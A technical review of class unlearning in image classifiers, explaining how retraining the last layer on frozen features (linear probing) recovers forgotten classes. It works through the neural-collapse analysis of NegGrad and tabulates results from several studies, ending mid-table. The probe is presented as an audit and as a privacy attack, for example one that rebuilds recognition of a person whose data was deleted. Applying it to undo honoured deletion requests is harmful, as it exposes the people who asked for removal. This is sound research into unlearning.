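# Linear probing of unlearned models: recovering forgotten classes by retraining the last layer

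## Class unlearning and the attack that retrains the last layer

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a trained model. In class unlearning, the data make up whole categories. For example, an image classifier trained on ten kinds of object should lose the ability to recognize one of them but still tell the other nine apart. The sure way to do this is to train a new model without the category, but that takes about as much computation as the original training and must be repeated for every request. Researchers have proposed methods that use less computation by editing the trained model, and many of these reduce its accuracy on the category to zero. However, replacing the edited model's last layer with a newly trained one, a procedure called linear probing, can often recover much of the lost accuracy.

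The most common reason to make a classifier forget a class is privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets individuals ask for their personal data to be deleted, and in some systems all the training data of a class belongs to one person. Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2022), in *Machine unlearning*, consider this case, which may arise in biometric applications and means that a deletion request covers the whole class. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, also mention outdated or biased images and models that rely on spurious correlations, and Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, add copyright and erroneous training data. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ESC*, point out that a person who files a deletion request may want both to stop the model from using the knowledge and to prevent anyone from extracting private information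 from it.

### Backbone, head and the retrained reference

A classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The backbone, written φ, is everything up to the last layer, and it turns an image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). The head is the last layer: a matrix W with one row per class, and a vector b with one number per class. The whole model is

f(x) = W φ(x) + b

and its prediction is the class with the highest score. The scores go by the name of logits. The head is tiny by comparison with the rest. In ResNet-18, a common image network, φ(x) has 512 entries, so a ten-class head holds 5,130 numbers in a network of about 11 million.

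Class unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, which contains every image of the class or classes to remove, and a retain set, which contains the rest. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. If the class to forget is "airplane", the forget set has 5,000 images and the retain set has 45,000. The separate test set has another 1,000 airplane images.

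The usual standard for success is the retrained reference, a network trained from scratch on only the retain set. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) states that the unlearned model should behave as if it had been trained only on the retain set. Baumhauer and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this requirement, both stated in terms of distributions because training is random. Strong unlearning yields the same distribution over models, including their weights, as retraining would. Weak unlearning matches only the distribution of outputs. They also show that a dishonest operator could satisfy the weak requirement without deleting anything, by training a clean network, storing it with the old one, and returning only the clean network's outputs.

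Le and colleagues place a requirement between these two: the distribution of the features must be close to that of the retrained reference. Linear probing works at this level.

Some researchers question using a retrained model as the standard for unlearning. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that retrained models vary with their training settings. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, Ha, Park and Yoon (2025) call retraining only a partial standard for class unlearning, because it removes the effect of particular samples rather than knowledge of a concept.

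### The methods under test

Ten methods recur in the experiments on probing. In brief:

- Fine-tuning on the retain set continues training without the forgotten class, in the hope that the network's grip on it fades.
- Random Label gives the forget images random labels and trains on them.
- SalUn (saliency unlearning) does the same but updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set.
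- NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forget set by gradient ascent while lowering it on the retain set by ordinary descent.
- SCRUB trains a student network to match the original on retain images and to diverge from it on forget images.
- UNSIR generates noise that maximises the error on the class, trains on this noise with some retain data to impair the network, then repairs it with retain data alone.
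- SVD projection uses singular value decomposition, a way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to locate directions specific to the forgotten class and suppress them in the weights, without gradient training.
- SSD (selective synaptic dampening) shrinks the weights that are far more important to the forget set than to the training data in general.
- Amnesiac unlearning, in its original form, logs the weight updates from each training batch and subtracts those that involved forgotten data; some benchmark code under the same name relabels the images at random instead.
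- Boundary Shrink relabels each forget image with the nearest wrong class and fine-tunes, so that neighbouring classes take over the territory.

An even simpler procedure, which Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) call "hiding" in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, serves as a baseline. It deletes the forgotten class's row from W and leaves everything else unchanged, so no image can receive that label. Because hiding changes only the head, a test that it passes cannot show whether an unlearning method has changed the backbone.

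### What the usual tests measure

Output forget accuracy is the unlearned model's own accuracy on images of the forgotten class. When a whole class is forgotten, the target is zero, because the retrained reference saw no examples with that label. The target is higher when only part of a class is forgotten. Golatkar and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network without a hundred images of one class, and it still classified about four in five of those images correctly because it had learned the class from the remaining images.

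Retain accuracy is accuracy on the remaining classes. Measuring it helps detect methods that forget by damaging the whole network, since a model with random weights would score very well if forgetting were the only measure.

The third common test is membership inference, in which an adversary tries to determine whether a given image was in the training set. Gao and colleagues omit it because they consider it irrelevant when a whole class is removed and the concern is whether anyone can recover the knowledge. Lee and colleagues include it because they think a deletion request also calls for protection against such attacks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* analyses how a retrained model treats forgotten samples and uses the results to build a stronger membership inference attack, which reveals vulnerabilities in existing methods.

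Part of this disagreement disappears once the two questions are separated. Membership inference tests whether particular images were used in training, while probing tests whether the network can now distinguish one kind of image from others. It can do this whether or not any particular image was in the training set, so a model could do well on either test and badly on the other.

### Retraining the head, step by step

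Write the unlearned network's backbone as φᵤ and its head as Wᵤ and bᵤ. The attack then runs as follows.

1. Freeze the backbone, so that no later step can alter φᵤ.
2. Pass labelled images of all classes, including the forgotten one, through the backbone and collect their feature vectors.
3. Discard Wᵤ and bᵤ, and train a new matrix W′ and a new vector b′ to predict the labels from the features.
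4. Pass held-out images of the forgotten class through φᵤ and the new head, and count how many receive the right label. That share is the probe forget accuracy.

Training in the third step means finding the W′ and b′ that minimise

Σᵢ CE( W′ φᵤ(xᵢ) + b′, yᵢ )

where yᵢ is the true label of image xᵢ and CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Nothing else in the expression varies:

| | Original model | After unlearning | After the probe |
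|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | φₒ | φᵤ (equal to φₒ if only the head changed) | φᵤ |
| Head | Wₒ, bₒ | Wᵤ, bᵤ | W′, b′ |

Because φᵤ is frozen, training the new head cannot improve the features. The head can only separate them with linear boundaries, so if it recognizes airplanes in new images, a linear boundary could already separate the airplane features from the rest. Probing is a narrow case of relearning, which is any further training that restores forgotten performance. When relearning also updates the backbone, it is harder to tell how much of the recovered performance comes from what the model had retained and how much comes from the new training.

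Retraining the last layer is also a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio (2016) note in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. In practice, people stop well short of the exact optimum. For example, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trains its probe for ten passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.001, and a longer run might give somewhat different figures.

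The choice of test images also matters. Gao and colleagues train the probe on the full training set and report its accuracy on the test set. In their opening comparison, Lee and colleagues measure accuracy on the forget set's own training images and divide it by the original model's accuracy on those images. This ratio is harder to interpret because, as Alain and Bengio warn, a probe with too many features can overfit and, in the extreme, fit even random labels, which makes its score meaningless. Testing on held-out images guards against this.

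### Variants of the probe

The probe above chooses among all the classes. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) uses a binary version, in which the new classifier predicts only whether an image has one of the forgotten labels. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, because random guessing gets 10% right in the all-class version with ten classes of equal size, but 50% in the binary version with equal numbers of forgotten and other images. The all-class probe also has to name the specific class, which includes telling the forgotten class from similar ones (such as a truck from a car). This is closer to what the original classifier did.

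Nearest-class-centre accuracy needs no training beyond averaging. One computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class k and assigns every image to the class whose mean is closest. This too is a linear head in disguise. The squared distance from φ(x) to μₖ is

‖φ(x)‖² − 2 μₖ·φ(x) + ‖μₖ‖²

and the first term is the same for every class, so choosing the smallest distance means choosing the largest value of 2 μₖ·φ(x) − ‖μₖ‖². That is a head with rows 2μₖ and offsets −‖μₖ‖². Ha and colleagues use this identity to write a row for the forgotten class straight into the unlearned head, from the mean of a few example images. The nearest-centre rule can occasionally beat the trained probe on the forgotten class, because the probe minimises its loss over all classes together and may give up some accuracy on one of them.

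A probe can also be trained on features from an earlier layer. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* defines its probe for features from any layer, as Alain and Bengio did. Scores from different depths have to be compared with care, because classes become easier to separate towards the end of an ordinary network. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on the thousand-class ImageNet dataset, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A low score at an early layer therefore doesn't show that unlearning changed that layer. Testing for that would require running the same probe on the original network at the same depth.

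### What the attack needs, and what it gains

Whoever runs the probe must be able to get feature vectors for images they choose. They can do this if they have the model's weights or can use a service that returns embeddings, another name for feature vectors. Final labels or logits alone are not enough for the procedure as described. The probe also requires labelled examples of the forgotten class and the other classes, but not the original model or even the unlearned model's last layer.

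This is close to a white-box attack, in which the adversary can see inside the model. Ha and colleagues observe that the adversary is often the operator of the service, who has carried out the deletion request, perhaps certified it, and still holds the network. In face recognition, the operator or anyone else can easily gather example images from social media.

This counts as an attack because, although the attacker already holds labelled images of the class, they gain a classifier that works on new ones. With some photographs of a person, for example, they can build a system that recognises that person in other photographs. They do not recover the deleted images or learn which images were in the training set.

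Even this gain overstates the harm done by failed unlearning, because the attacker could instead fit a head to another backbone that was never trained on the class. Probing also recovers the class from networks retrained without it, so failed unlearning accounts only for the attacker's gain over what such a network would offer. By this measure, the plain probe is a rather weak attack wherever good public backbones exist. It is probably more serious where the domain is specialised and the attacker has few images or little computing power.

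The probe is easier to justify as an audit than as an attack, because the auditor only wants to know whether the features still separate the class and doesn't need to assume an adversary. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) argues generally for judging unlearning by a network's internal representations as well as its outputs. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) uses the probe only as an after-the-fact diagnostic, and its own attack doesn't use the real labelled images that the probe requires. *Erased, but Not Gone* regards the probe as a useful sanity check but not a complete account of whether a model resembles a retrained one.

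An operator who has honoured a deletion request should no longer hold the forget set, so they have to either run the audit before deleting the images or use new images of the same class.

### Early history

Linear probes were originally a tool for studying networks and had no connection to forgetting. Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the features at each layer without letting them influence the network, and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. In a small network for handwritten digits with random, untrained weights, probes on the hidden layers brought the test error down from 8% to 2%, which shows that a probe can succeed on features that training never shaped.

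Golatkar and colleagues brought the concern about hidden knowledge into unlearning, in a paper that first appeared in November 2019 and then at a computer vision conference in 2020. They imagine the digit 6 asking for removal from a digit recogniser, and ask whether it is enough to suppress the output. Their answer uses the idea of a readout function, meaning anything an attacker might compute from the weights. They measure the difference between two probability distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero only when the two coincide, and they show that for any readout

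KL( readout of unlearned ‖ readout of reference ) ≤ KL( weights of unlearned ‖ weights of reference )

where "reference" stands for networks trained without the forget set. If the weights match in distribution, no readout can tell the two kinds of network apart. Probe forget accuracy is such a readout once the probing images and settings are fixed. A systematic gap between unlearned and retrained networks therefore shows that strong unlearning has failed, whereas the absence of a gap leaves every other readout open.

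Golatkar and colleagues did not try a linear probe. Their closest measure was relearn time, the number of passes over the forgotten data that a network needs before its loss on that data falls to a set level. Negative gradient and random labels did well on error rates, but the networks relearned the data very quickly, and the researchers concluded that these methods had removed very little information.

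In February 2020, Baumhauer and colleagues released the first version of their work on linear filtration. This method multiplies W by a matrix F chosen so that images of the deleted class receive natural-looking scores for the remaining classes. To test the method, they trained a second classifier to detect, from the logits alone, whether a network had ever been trained on the class. They scored this detector from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. On CIFAR-10, a nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.609 when they simply removed the class's output and 0.146 when they applied the filter.

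The paper also tests retraining only the head on the remaining classes, with the backbone fixed. This is the same operation as the probe, except that it leaves out the forgotten class and aims to remove that class rather than recover it. This retraining did worst, at 0.951. The paper acknowledges that filtration is shallow and presents it only as weak unlearning. Filtration replaces W with FW and leaves φ unchanged, so a probe on the filtered model would use the same features and reach the same accuracy as a probe on the original.

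## Why a network can stop naming a class and keep its features: the mathematics

A head discards most of what the backbone produces, so very different feature vectors can give the same scores. A small change to the head can also remove a class from the predictions without changing the class's features. Both facts have short proofs.

### Different features, identical outputs

*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that an unlearned model can match a retrained reference on every training image and still have different features. The proof constructs such a model. Write φᵣ for the reference's backbone and W for its head, and pick a nonzero vector z with Wz = 0. Such vectors always exist when features have more entries than there are classes. In a ten-class ResNet-18, with its 512 entries, they fill a space of at least 502 dimensions. Now define the unlearned model's features as

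φᵤ(x) = φᵣ(x) + z  if x is in the forget set

φᵤ(x) = φᵣ(x)  if x is in the retain set

and keep the head W. On a forget image the scores are

Wφᵤ(x) = Wφᵣ(x) + Wz = Wφᵣ(x)

and on a retain image nothing has changed. The two models agree on every score, so accuracy on these images, or any membership test that uses only outputs, gives the same result for both.

The features still differ, and a linear function can detect the difference. For any vector w with w·z ≠ 0 (such as z itself), the unlearned model's value of w·φ(x) differs from the reference's by exactly w·z on every forget image.

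This compares two networks, but a probe has to separate forget images from retain images within one network, which requires z to be long enough. Let M be the largest component in the direction of z among the reference's feature vectors for retain images, and let m be the smallest among those for forget images. If z is longer than M − m, a single threshold along that direction separates the two groups after the shift. W maps every multiple of z to zero, so z can be made as long as needed.

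The paper calls its theorem modest. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but leaves open whether any unlearning method would produce one. The construction is also somewhat artificial, because the definition of φᵤ depends on whether an image belongs to the forget set. A real backbone that added z to new airplane images would need some computation that picks out airplanes, and unlearning was supposed to remove that computation.

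### Neural collapse

The other mechanism keeps the features fixed and changes the head. To analyse it, one needs to know how features and head fit together before unlearning. Gao and colleagues take their description from neural collapse, a regularity that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) reported in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets, and continued well past the point where the training error reaches zero. In this last phase, four properties emerge together:

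- NC1: the features of each class's training images gather at the class mean, so the variation within a class shrinks towards zero.
- NC2: the class means, measured from their common average, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another, with the angles as wide as possible.
- NC3: the head's row for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean, up to a common scale.
- NC4: the head's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

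The arrangement in NC2 has the name simplex equiangular tight frame. With three classes it is an equilateral triangle, whose corners lie 120° apart as seen from the centre, and with ten classes the angle is about 96°. If μᵢ stands for the mean of class i, measured from the common average and scaled to length one, then for K classes

‖μᵢ‖ = 1,  μᵢ·μⱼ = −1/(K − 1) for i ≠ j,  μ₁ + … + μ_K = 0

which is how Le and colleagues write it. The last identity does most of the work below.

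*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that the characteristics of collapse appear before the training error reaches zero and strengthen gradually afterwards. An ordinary trained network should therefore satisfy the four properties approximately.

### What NegGrad does to the head

In a collapsed network, each row of the head points along its own class mean. Gao and colleagues ask what happens to the rows if the features stay fixed and one trains the head on the objective of NegGrad+, which their proof calls NegGrad. Because every class has shrunk to a single point, the loss has one term per class. With k as the forgotten class, it is

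L = 1/(K − 1) · Σᵢ≠ₖ CE(Wμᵢ, i) − CE(Wμₖ, k) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

The final term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without it, the loss would have no minimum, because the second term could keep falling as the weights grew.

At a stationary point the gradient for every row is zero. The gradient of cross-entropy for one row is the feature vector times the probability that the head gives to that row's class, minus one if the class is correct. The retained classes are interchangeable, so five probabilities describe a symmetric solution. At a retained class's mean, the head gives p to the correct class, q to each other retained class and r to class k. At μₖ it gives s to each retained class and t to class k. For a retained class j, setting the gradient to zero yields

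λwⱼ = 1/(K − 1) · [ μⱼ − pμⱼ − q · (sum of the other retained means) ] + sμₖ

Because all the means add up to zero, the sum in the bracket equals −μⱼ − μₖ. Substituting this, and doing the same for the forgotten row, gives

λwⱼ = (1 − p + q)/(K − 1) · μⱼ + [ s + q/(K − 1) ] · μₖ

λwₖ = −[ 1 − t − r/(K − 1) ] · μₖ

Equation 9 in the paper's appendix has a sign error here: its factor in front of μⱼ amounts to 1 + p − q. A simple check favours the version above. If the head already classifies a retained class with certainty, so that p = 1 and q = 0, the class's own loss term has no gradient and the factor should vanish. It does above, while the printed factor would equal 2. Both factors are positive, so the error doesn't affect the form of the result, which is Proposition 1:

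wⱼ = αμⱼ + βμₖ for every retained class j,  wₖ = −δμₖ

Gao and colleagues write δ as 1 − γ and drop λ, which only rescales all the rows by the same factor. The forgotten class's row now points directly away from that class's mean, the extreme case of feature-classifier misalignment.

Two steps in the appendix's proof need more care. δ is positive only if t + r/(K − 1) is below one, and the reason given in the appendix, that each term is below one, isn't enough. The bound does hold whenever t is below 1 − 1/(K − 1), or 8/9 with ten classes, so it holds once the head is no longer nearly certain about the forgotten images. The symmetry is also in effect an assumption, because the lemma used to derive it relies on c·eˣ = x having only one solution. That is true for negative c, but c is positive in the term for the forgotten class, and there can then be two solutions. The lemma therefore doesn't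 rule out other stationary points, such as ones where a single retained class receives most of the forgotten images.

Gao and colleagues prove in Corollary 1 that the resulting model has zero accuracy on the forgotten class's training images if the classifier chooses the row with the smallest angle to the features. The forgotten row's cosine with μₖ is −1, the lowest possible value. With three or more classes, every retained row has a higher cosine, because its αμⱼ term keeps it from pointing exactly opposite to μₖ.

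The same result holds for an ordinary head, which compares scores instead of angles. Adding the equations for all K rows cancels the right-hand sides, so the rows sum to zero, and so do their scores at μₖ. The forgotten class scores −δ there, and each retained class scores δ/(K − 1), which is higher.

### A worked example with three classes

Let the class means be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), and forget class one. Suppose that unlearning leaves the head with the rows

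w₁ = (−0.8, 0),  w₂ = (−0.1, 0.693),  w₃ = (−0.1, −0.693)

These weights have the form of Proposition 1, with α = 0.8, β = 0.3 and δ = 0.8. The values are round numbers for illustration. They are not an exact stationary point, because the weights don't sum to zero. An image of class two has features (−0.5, 0.866), so its score for class two is (−0.1)(−0.5) + (0.693)(0.866) = 0.65. The other scores are calculated the same way. Each cell below lists the scores for classes one, two and three, in that order.

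| Image of | Scores after unlearning | Prediction | Scores with the means as rows | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class one | −0.80, −0.10, −0.10 | two or three (tie) | 1.00, −0.50, −0.50 | one |
| Class two | 0.40, 0.65, −0.55 | two | −0.50, 1.00, −0.50 | two |
| Class three | 0.40, −0.55, 0.65 | three | −0.50, −0.50, 1.00 | three |

The unlearned head assigns none of these images to class one and still classifies the other two classes correctly, which is perfect unlearning by the usual tests. Restoring the class means as the head's rows recovers all three classes without changing the features. A probe trained on these features with some weight decay would have rows in the same three directions, because the training problem is convex and symmetric across the classes.

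Unlearning moves the decision boundaries closer to the retained classes, although the predictions here don't show it. The head still assigns feature vectors to class one if they lie within about 45° of the direction (−1, 0), which is opposite the class's own images. The means of classes two and three lie 60° from that direction, so they are only about 15° from the nearest boundary, compared with 60° before unlearning. With real features, which scatter around their means, some retained images would probably be misclassified as class one.

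A real head also has an offset for each class, which Proposition 1 leaves out, and lowering one offset would be enough to stop the network naming that class. If the rows stay equal to the class means and the offset for class one drops from zero to below −1.5, the head no longer picks class one for its own images, and the other classes are unaffected.

### The retained classes

Corollary 1 covers only the forgotten class. For the retained classes to survive as well, each must outscore class k at its own mean. In the notation of Proposition 1, this means

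(K − 1)α > β + δ

The example satisfies this condition, with 1.6 on the left and 1.1 on the right, but the symmetric stationary point of the loss does not. The rows sum to zero there, so δ = (K − 1)β − α and the condition reduces to α > β. Substituting the formulas for α and β gives t > p. But t is below 1/K if the head has forgotten class k, and p must be above 1/K for a retained class to win at its own mean. So t > p cannot hold, whatever the number of classes or the amount of weight decay.

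With three classes and λ = 1, the solution is roughly α = 0.41, β = 0.52 and δ = 0.62. An image of class two then scores 0.16 for class two and 0.31 for class one. So a head trained on this loss until it reached the symmetric solution would assign the forgotten label to every retained image and to none of the forgotten ones.

In practice nobody trains that long, and the early steps look different. If unlearning starts from a collapsed head, every row is initially a constant c times its class mean. As long as the head classifies the retained classes with high confidence, their part of the loss has almost no gradient. The ascent term then moves the forgotten row away from μₖ and moves each retained row towards μₖ by 1/(K − 1) of that distance. With ten classes, the forgotten row moves nine times as far as any other. This explains why Gao and colleagues describe the retained rows as shifting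 only minimally, although Proposition 1 puts no such limit on β.

If we count only these steps and ignore weight decay, the class disappears from the predictions once its row has moved a distance c and reached zero. The head still predicts the retained classes until the distance reaches (K − 1)c. This leaves a wide interval, from c to 9c with ten classes, in which the head has forgotten one class and preserved the others. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues run NegGrad+ for three passes over the data with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a capped gradient size, which probably stops the row inside this interval.

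### The assumption of fixed features

The derivation assumes a fixed backbone, so it can only show that changing the head is enough to reduce output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Hiding, which deletes the class's row from the head, already shows this without any theory of collapse. Proposition 1 adds that a common unlearning objective pushes the head towards the same outcome. It cannot show that real methods work only through the head, because it assumes the backbone does not change.

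When NegGrad may update the whole network, the same loss also moves the features. Starting from a collapsed network, the ascent term pushes a forgotten image's feature vector along −μₖ, towards the common centre of all the classes. Moving the features and turning the row both reduce the loss by lowering the class's score, and how much each contributes in a real run has to be measured because the algebra doesn't determine it. Gao and colleagues find that the forgotten class's row is badly misaligned after unlearning, and that updating only the head gives similar output accuracies in most settings. The second result again shows that changing the head is sufficient, while the misalignment is more direct evidence of what the methods change.

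The assumption of collapse is safer for training images than for new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) find that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapses on its training images but not on new ones. They also argue that full collapse on new images is unrealistic, because it would have to hold for training sets of any size, and one could then extract the best possible classifier from a network trained on only ten images. Even on training images, the variation within classes does not always become negligible, as with VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

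Probe forget accuracy is measured on held-out images, but the mathematics predicts perfect recovery only on the training images of a fully collapsed network with an unchanged backbone. It gives no figure for new images, because their features are scattered and some lie closer to the wrong mean. A probe can still work without full collapse if a linear boundary can mostly separate the features. Gao and colleagues' original CIFAR-10 networks meet this weaker condition. On test images of the classes chosen for forgetting, the head averages 93.98% accuracy and the nearest-centre rule 93.99%. If unlearning left such a backbone unchanged, an attacker could recompute the class means and recover essentially all of the original accuracy.

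## Experiments: accuracy recovered by a new classifier on frozen features

Real unlearning methods usually update the backbone as well as the head, so theory alone cannot predict how much accuracy on a forgotten class a new head will recover. Gao and colleagues measured this directly for seven methods on three image datasets. They ran the probe with full labels, training the new head on every training image, including those of the forgotten class.

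### Forgetting one class of CIFAR-10

Gao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 300 passes over the data. They then ran each unlearning method for three passes, except SVD projection, which needs no gradient training. They unlearned each of the ten classes in turn, and every figure below is a percentage on test images, averaged over the ten choices of forgotten class. The paper does not give the probe's optimiser or the length of its training.

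| Network | Forgotten class: output | Forgotten class: probe | Forgotten class: nearest centre | Retained classes: output | Retained classes: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.99 | 93.98 | 94.02 |
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 77.35 | 47.06 | 94.74 | 90.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 47.67 | 89.71 | 89.63 | 94.26 | 93.94 |
| Random Label | 0.00 | 92.49 | 80.25 | 92.93 | 92.65 |
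| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.70 | 93.19 | 93.05 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 | 85.29 | 62.72 | 91.84 | 89.71 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | 55.30 | 91.37 | 91.71 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 52.00 | 92.85 | 92.14 |
| SVD projection | 0.00 | 61.80 | 34.54 | 92.02 | 90.44 |

Every method except fine-tuning brings output forget accuracy to zero or close to it, and the probe then recovers between 62% and 93%. The probe's accuracy is within two points of the original network's for Random Label and SalUn. The abstract's claim that probing can recover nearly the original accuracy holds for these two methods but not for SCRUB, NegGrad+ or SVD projection, where the probe falls 19 to 32 points short. The probe would have reached about 94% on an unchanged backbone, so these three methods must have altered the features in a way that makes the class harder to separate.

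Probe accuracy also varies between classes, with a standard deviation of 3 to 8 points depending on the method, so a difference of a point or two between methods means little.

For Random Label, Gao and colleagues also tracked the three measures during unlearning, with airplane as the forgotten class. Output accuracy fell to nearly zero, as intended, within the first few iterations. Probe and nearest-class-centre accuracy hardly changed for the rest of the run, so further training did little to the features.

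Nearest-class-centre accuracy is a stricter test of feature geometry than probe accuracy, which requires only a linear boundary between classes. Gao and colleagues take the high nearest-centre scores as a sign that forgotten features still cluster around their class means. This fits SalUn, at 93.70%, and largely fits Random Label. It fits SVD projection poorly. The probe still classifies 62% of the forgotten images correctly under that method, but only about a third are closest to their own class mean.

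### What the labels contribute

In these experiments the new head trains on all 5,000 labelled images of the forgotten class, the same images that unlearning was supposed to remove. High probe accuracy therefore shows that the labels and the frozen features are together sufficient to recognise the class, but without a comparison it does not show that the features depend on the deleted images. The retrained reference's backbone was never trained on the class, yet its probe reaches 77.35% using features learned from the other nine classes. That is higher than the figure for SCRUB, NegGrad+ or SVD projection. SCRUB's 74.79% is therefore not evidence of leftover knowledge, even though it is far above the model's output accuracy of zero.

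Probe forget accuracy also doesn't count images of other classes that the new head wrongly assigns to the forgotten class. Retain accuracy under the same probe partly reflects these errors. With SalUn, replacing the old head with the probe lowers retain accuracy by 0.14 points, or about 13 of the 9,000 retained test images. With the retrained reference, it drops by 4.25 points, or about 380 images. Most of these are presumably images that the probe now mistakes for the forgotten class, a label that the reference's own head was not trained to assign. The two backbones therefore differ by more than the 15-point gap in their probe forget accuracies.

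### Larger datasets and several classes at once

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 and, with a ResNet-50, on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They also had models forget several classes at once. Each cell in the table below shows output, probe and nearest-class-centre accuracy on the forgotten classes, in that order, rounded to one decimal place.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
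|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.9 / 94.0 / 93.9 | 74.4 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 75.9 / 75.9 / 75.7 | 58.8 / 60.8 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 66.1 / 65.0 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0 / 67.3 / 37.1 | 0.0 / 85.2 / 70.4 | 0.0 / 60.9 / 43.2 | 0.0 / 46.4 / 71.2 | 0.0 / 30.4 / 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 52.5 / 90.4 / 88.8 | 53.2 / 73.8 / 73.2 | 65.0 / 74.5 / 73.6 | 37.6 / 56.0 / 57.6 | 50.9 / 63.8 / 63.6 |
| Random Label | 0.0 / 90.3 / 73.2 | 0.0 / 79.0 / 87.2 | 0.0 / 72.1 / 62.2 | 0.4 / 58.0 / 69.2 | 1.0 / 57.8 / 42.7 |
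| SalUn | 0.0 / 89.6 / 68.5 | 0.0 / 77.8 / 85.6 | 0.1 / 72.7 / 63.3 | 0.4 / 55.6 / 68.8 | 3.4 / 56.5 / 39.7 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 / 70.6 / 49.4 | 3.8 / 73.6 / 71.0 | 14.6 / 67.6 / 59.2 | 0.0 / 61.2 / 59.2 | 9.7 / 61.1 / 56.1 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 / 78.2 / 47.5 | 0.2 / 72.4 / 72.4 | 0.3 / 66.9 / 53.6 | 1.2 / 56.0 / 60.4 | 5.5 / 56.9 / 53.5 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 / 73.9 / 59.2 | 0.0 / 67.2 / 41.4 | 0.3 / 62.3 / 41.2 | 0.0 / 58.0 / 37.6 | 0.0 / 54.7 / 36.8 |
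| SVD projection | 57.4 / 83.6 / 72.3 | 0.0 / 67.0 / 64.8 | 55.6 / 74.1 / 72.2 | 2.0 / 60.4 / 60.0 | 59.0 / 63.6 / 65.0 |

Recovery also occurs beyond CIFAR-10 and when several classes are removed. After the removal of twenty Tiny-ImageNet classes, the probe reaches 55% to 61% accuracy for the methods that had largely forgotten them at the output, compared with 66% for the original model. This comparison excludes SVD projection because, whenever several classes are removed, it still classifies more than half of their images correctly at the output, so its high probe accuracy there is not evidence of hidden knowledge.

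The ranking of methods is much less stable than the recovery. When the number of forgotten CIFAR-10 classes increases from one to three, the accuracy recovered by the probe falls from 85% to 71% for UNSIR but rises from 67% to 74% for NegGrad+. With one forgotten Tiny-ImageNet class, all seven methods are within six points of one another. Training settings probably explain part of this, since NegGrad+ uses a learning rate of 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on CIFAR-100. Each result is for a method at a particular setting, and could change considerably at a different one.

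Single-class results on the larger datasets are also based on few test images. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class and Tiny-ImageNet has 50, and Gao and colleagues averaged over five classes on each dataset. Random Label's 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet is one image out of 250. On CIFAR-100, SalUn's probe accuracy exceeds the original network's by 2.8 points, or 14 images out of 500.

After Random Label unlearns a single CIFAR-100 class, nearest-class-centre accuracy on that class is 87.2%, against 75.0% for the original network, a difference that is harder to attribute to noise. It would be strange if unlearning a class made it easier to recognise. Compared with its results on the original network, the nearest-centre rule gets about 12 more of the 100 forgotten images right but about 200 more of the 9,900 retained images wrong. It may be assigning the forgotten label too often, which would raise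 accuracy on that class and lower it on the others.

One row of the published figures looks wrong. On Tiny-ImageNet, SVD projection's nearest-class-centre results match the original network's to two decimals for both retained and forgotten classes, although its probe results differ. A copying error seems the most likely explanation, so these entries are best left out of any argument.

### Vision transformers

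In an appendix, Gao and colleagues also test ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on each dataset for ten epochs. On one Tiny-ImageNet class, the probe raises accuracy from 7.2% to 82.8% for Random Label, from 7.6% to 81.6% for SalUn and from 0% to 75.2% for NegGrad+. The original network's probe accuracy is 81.2%.

Recovery on this class is complete for Random Label and SalUn, but these results are weak evidence about unlearning. The retrained reference reaches 77.6% on the same class and 97.7% on a CIFAR-10 class, close to the original model's 98.2%. The reference omits the forgotten class only from fine-tuning. Its backbone was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains all of Tiny-ImageNet's classes, so it had already been trained on the "unseen" class. No method could remove the class from such features by undoing only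 the fine-tuning.

### A second study on CIFAR-10

*Erased, but Not Gone* reports a similar experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in which the probe recovers much less accuracy. The new head trains on the whole training set with the original labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent and the short setting described earlier.

| Network | Forgotten class: output | Forgotten class: probe | Retained classes: output | Retained classes: probe |
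|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65 | 98.20 | 98.35 | 98.11 |
| Retrained reference | 0.00 | 45.14 | 98.74 | 98.26 |
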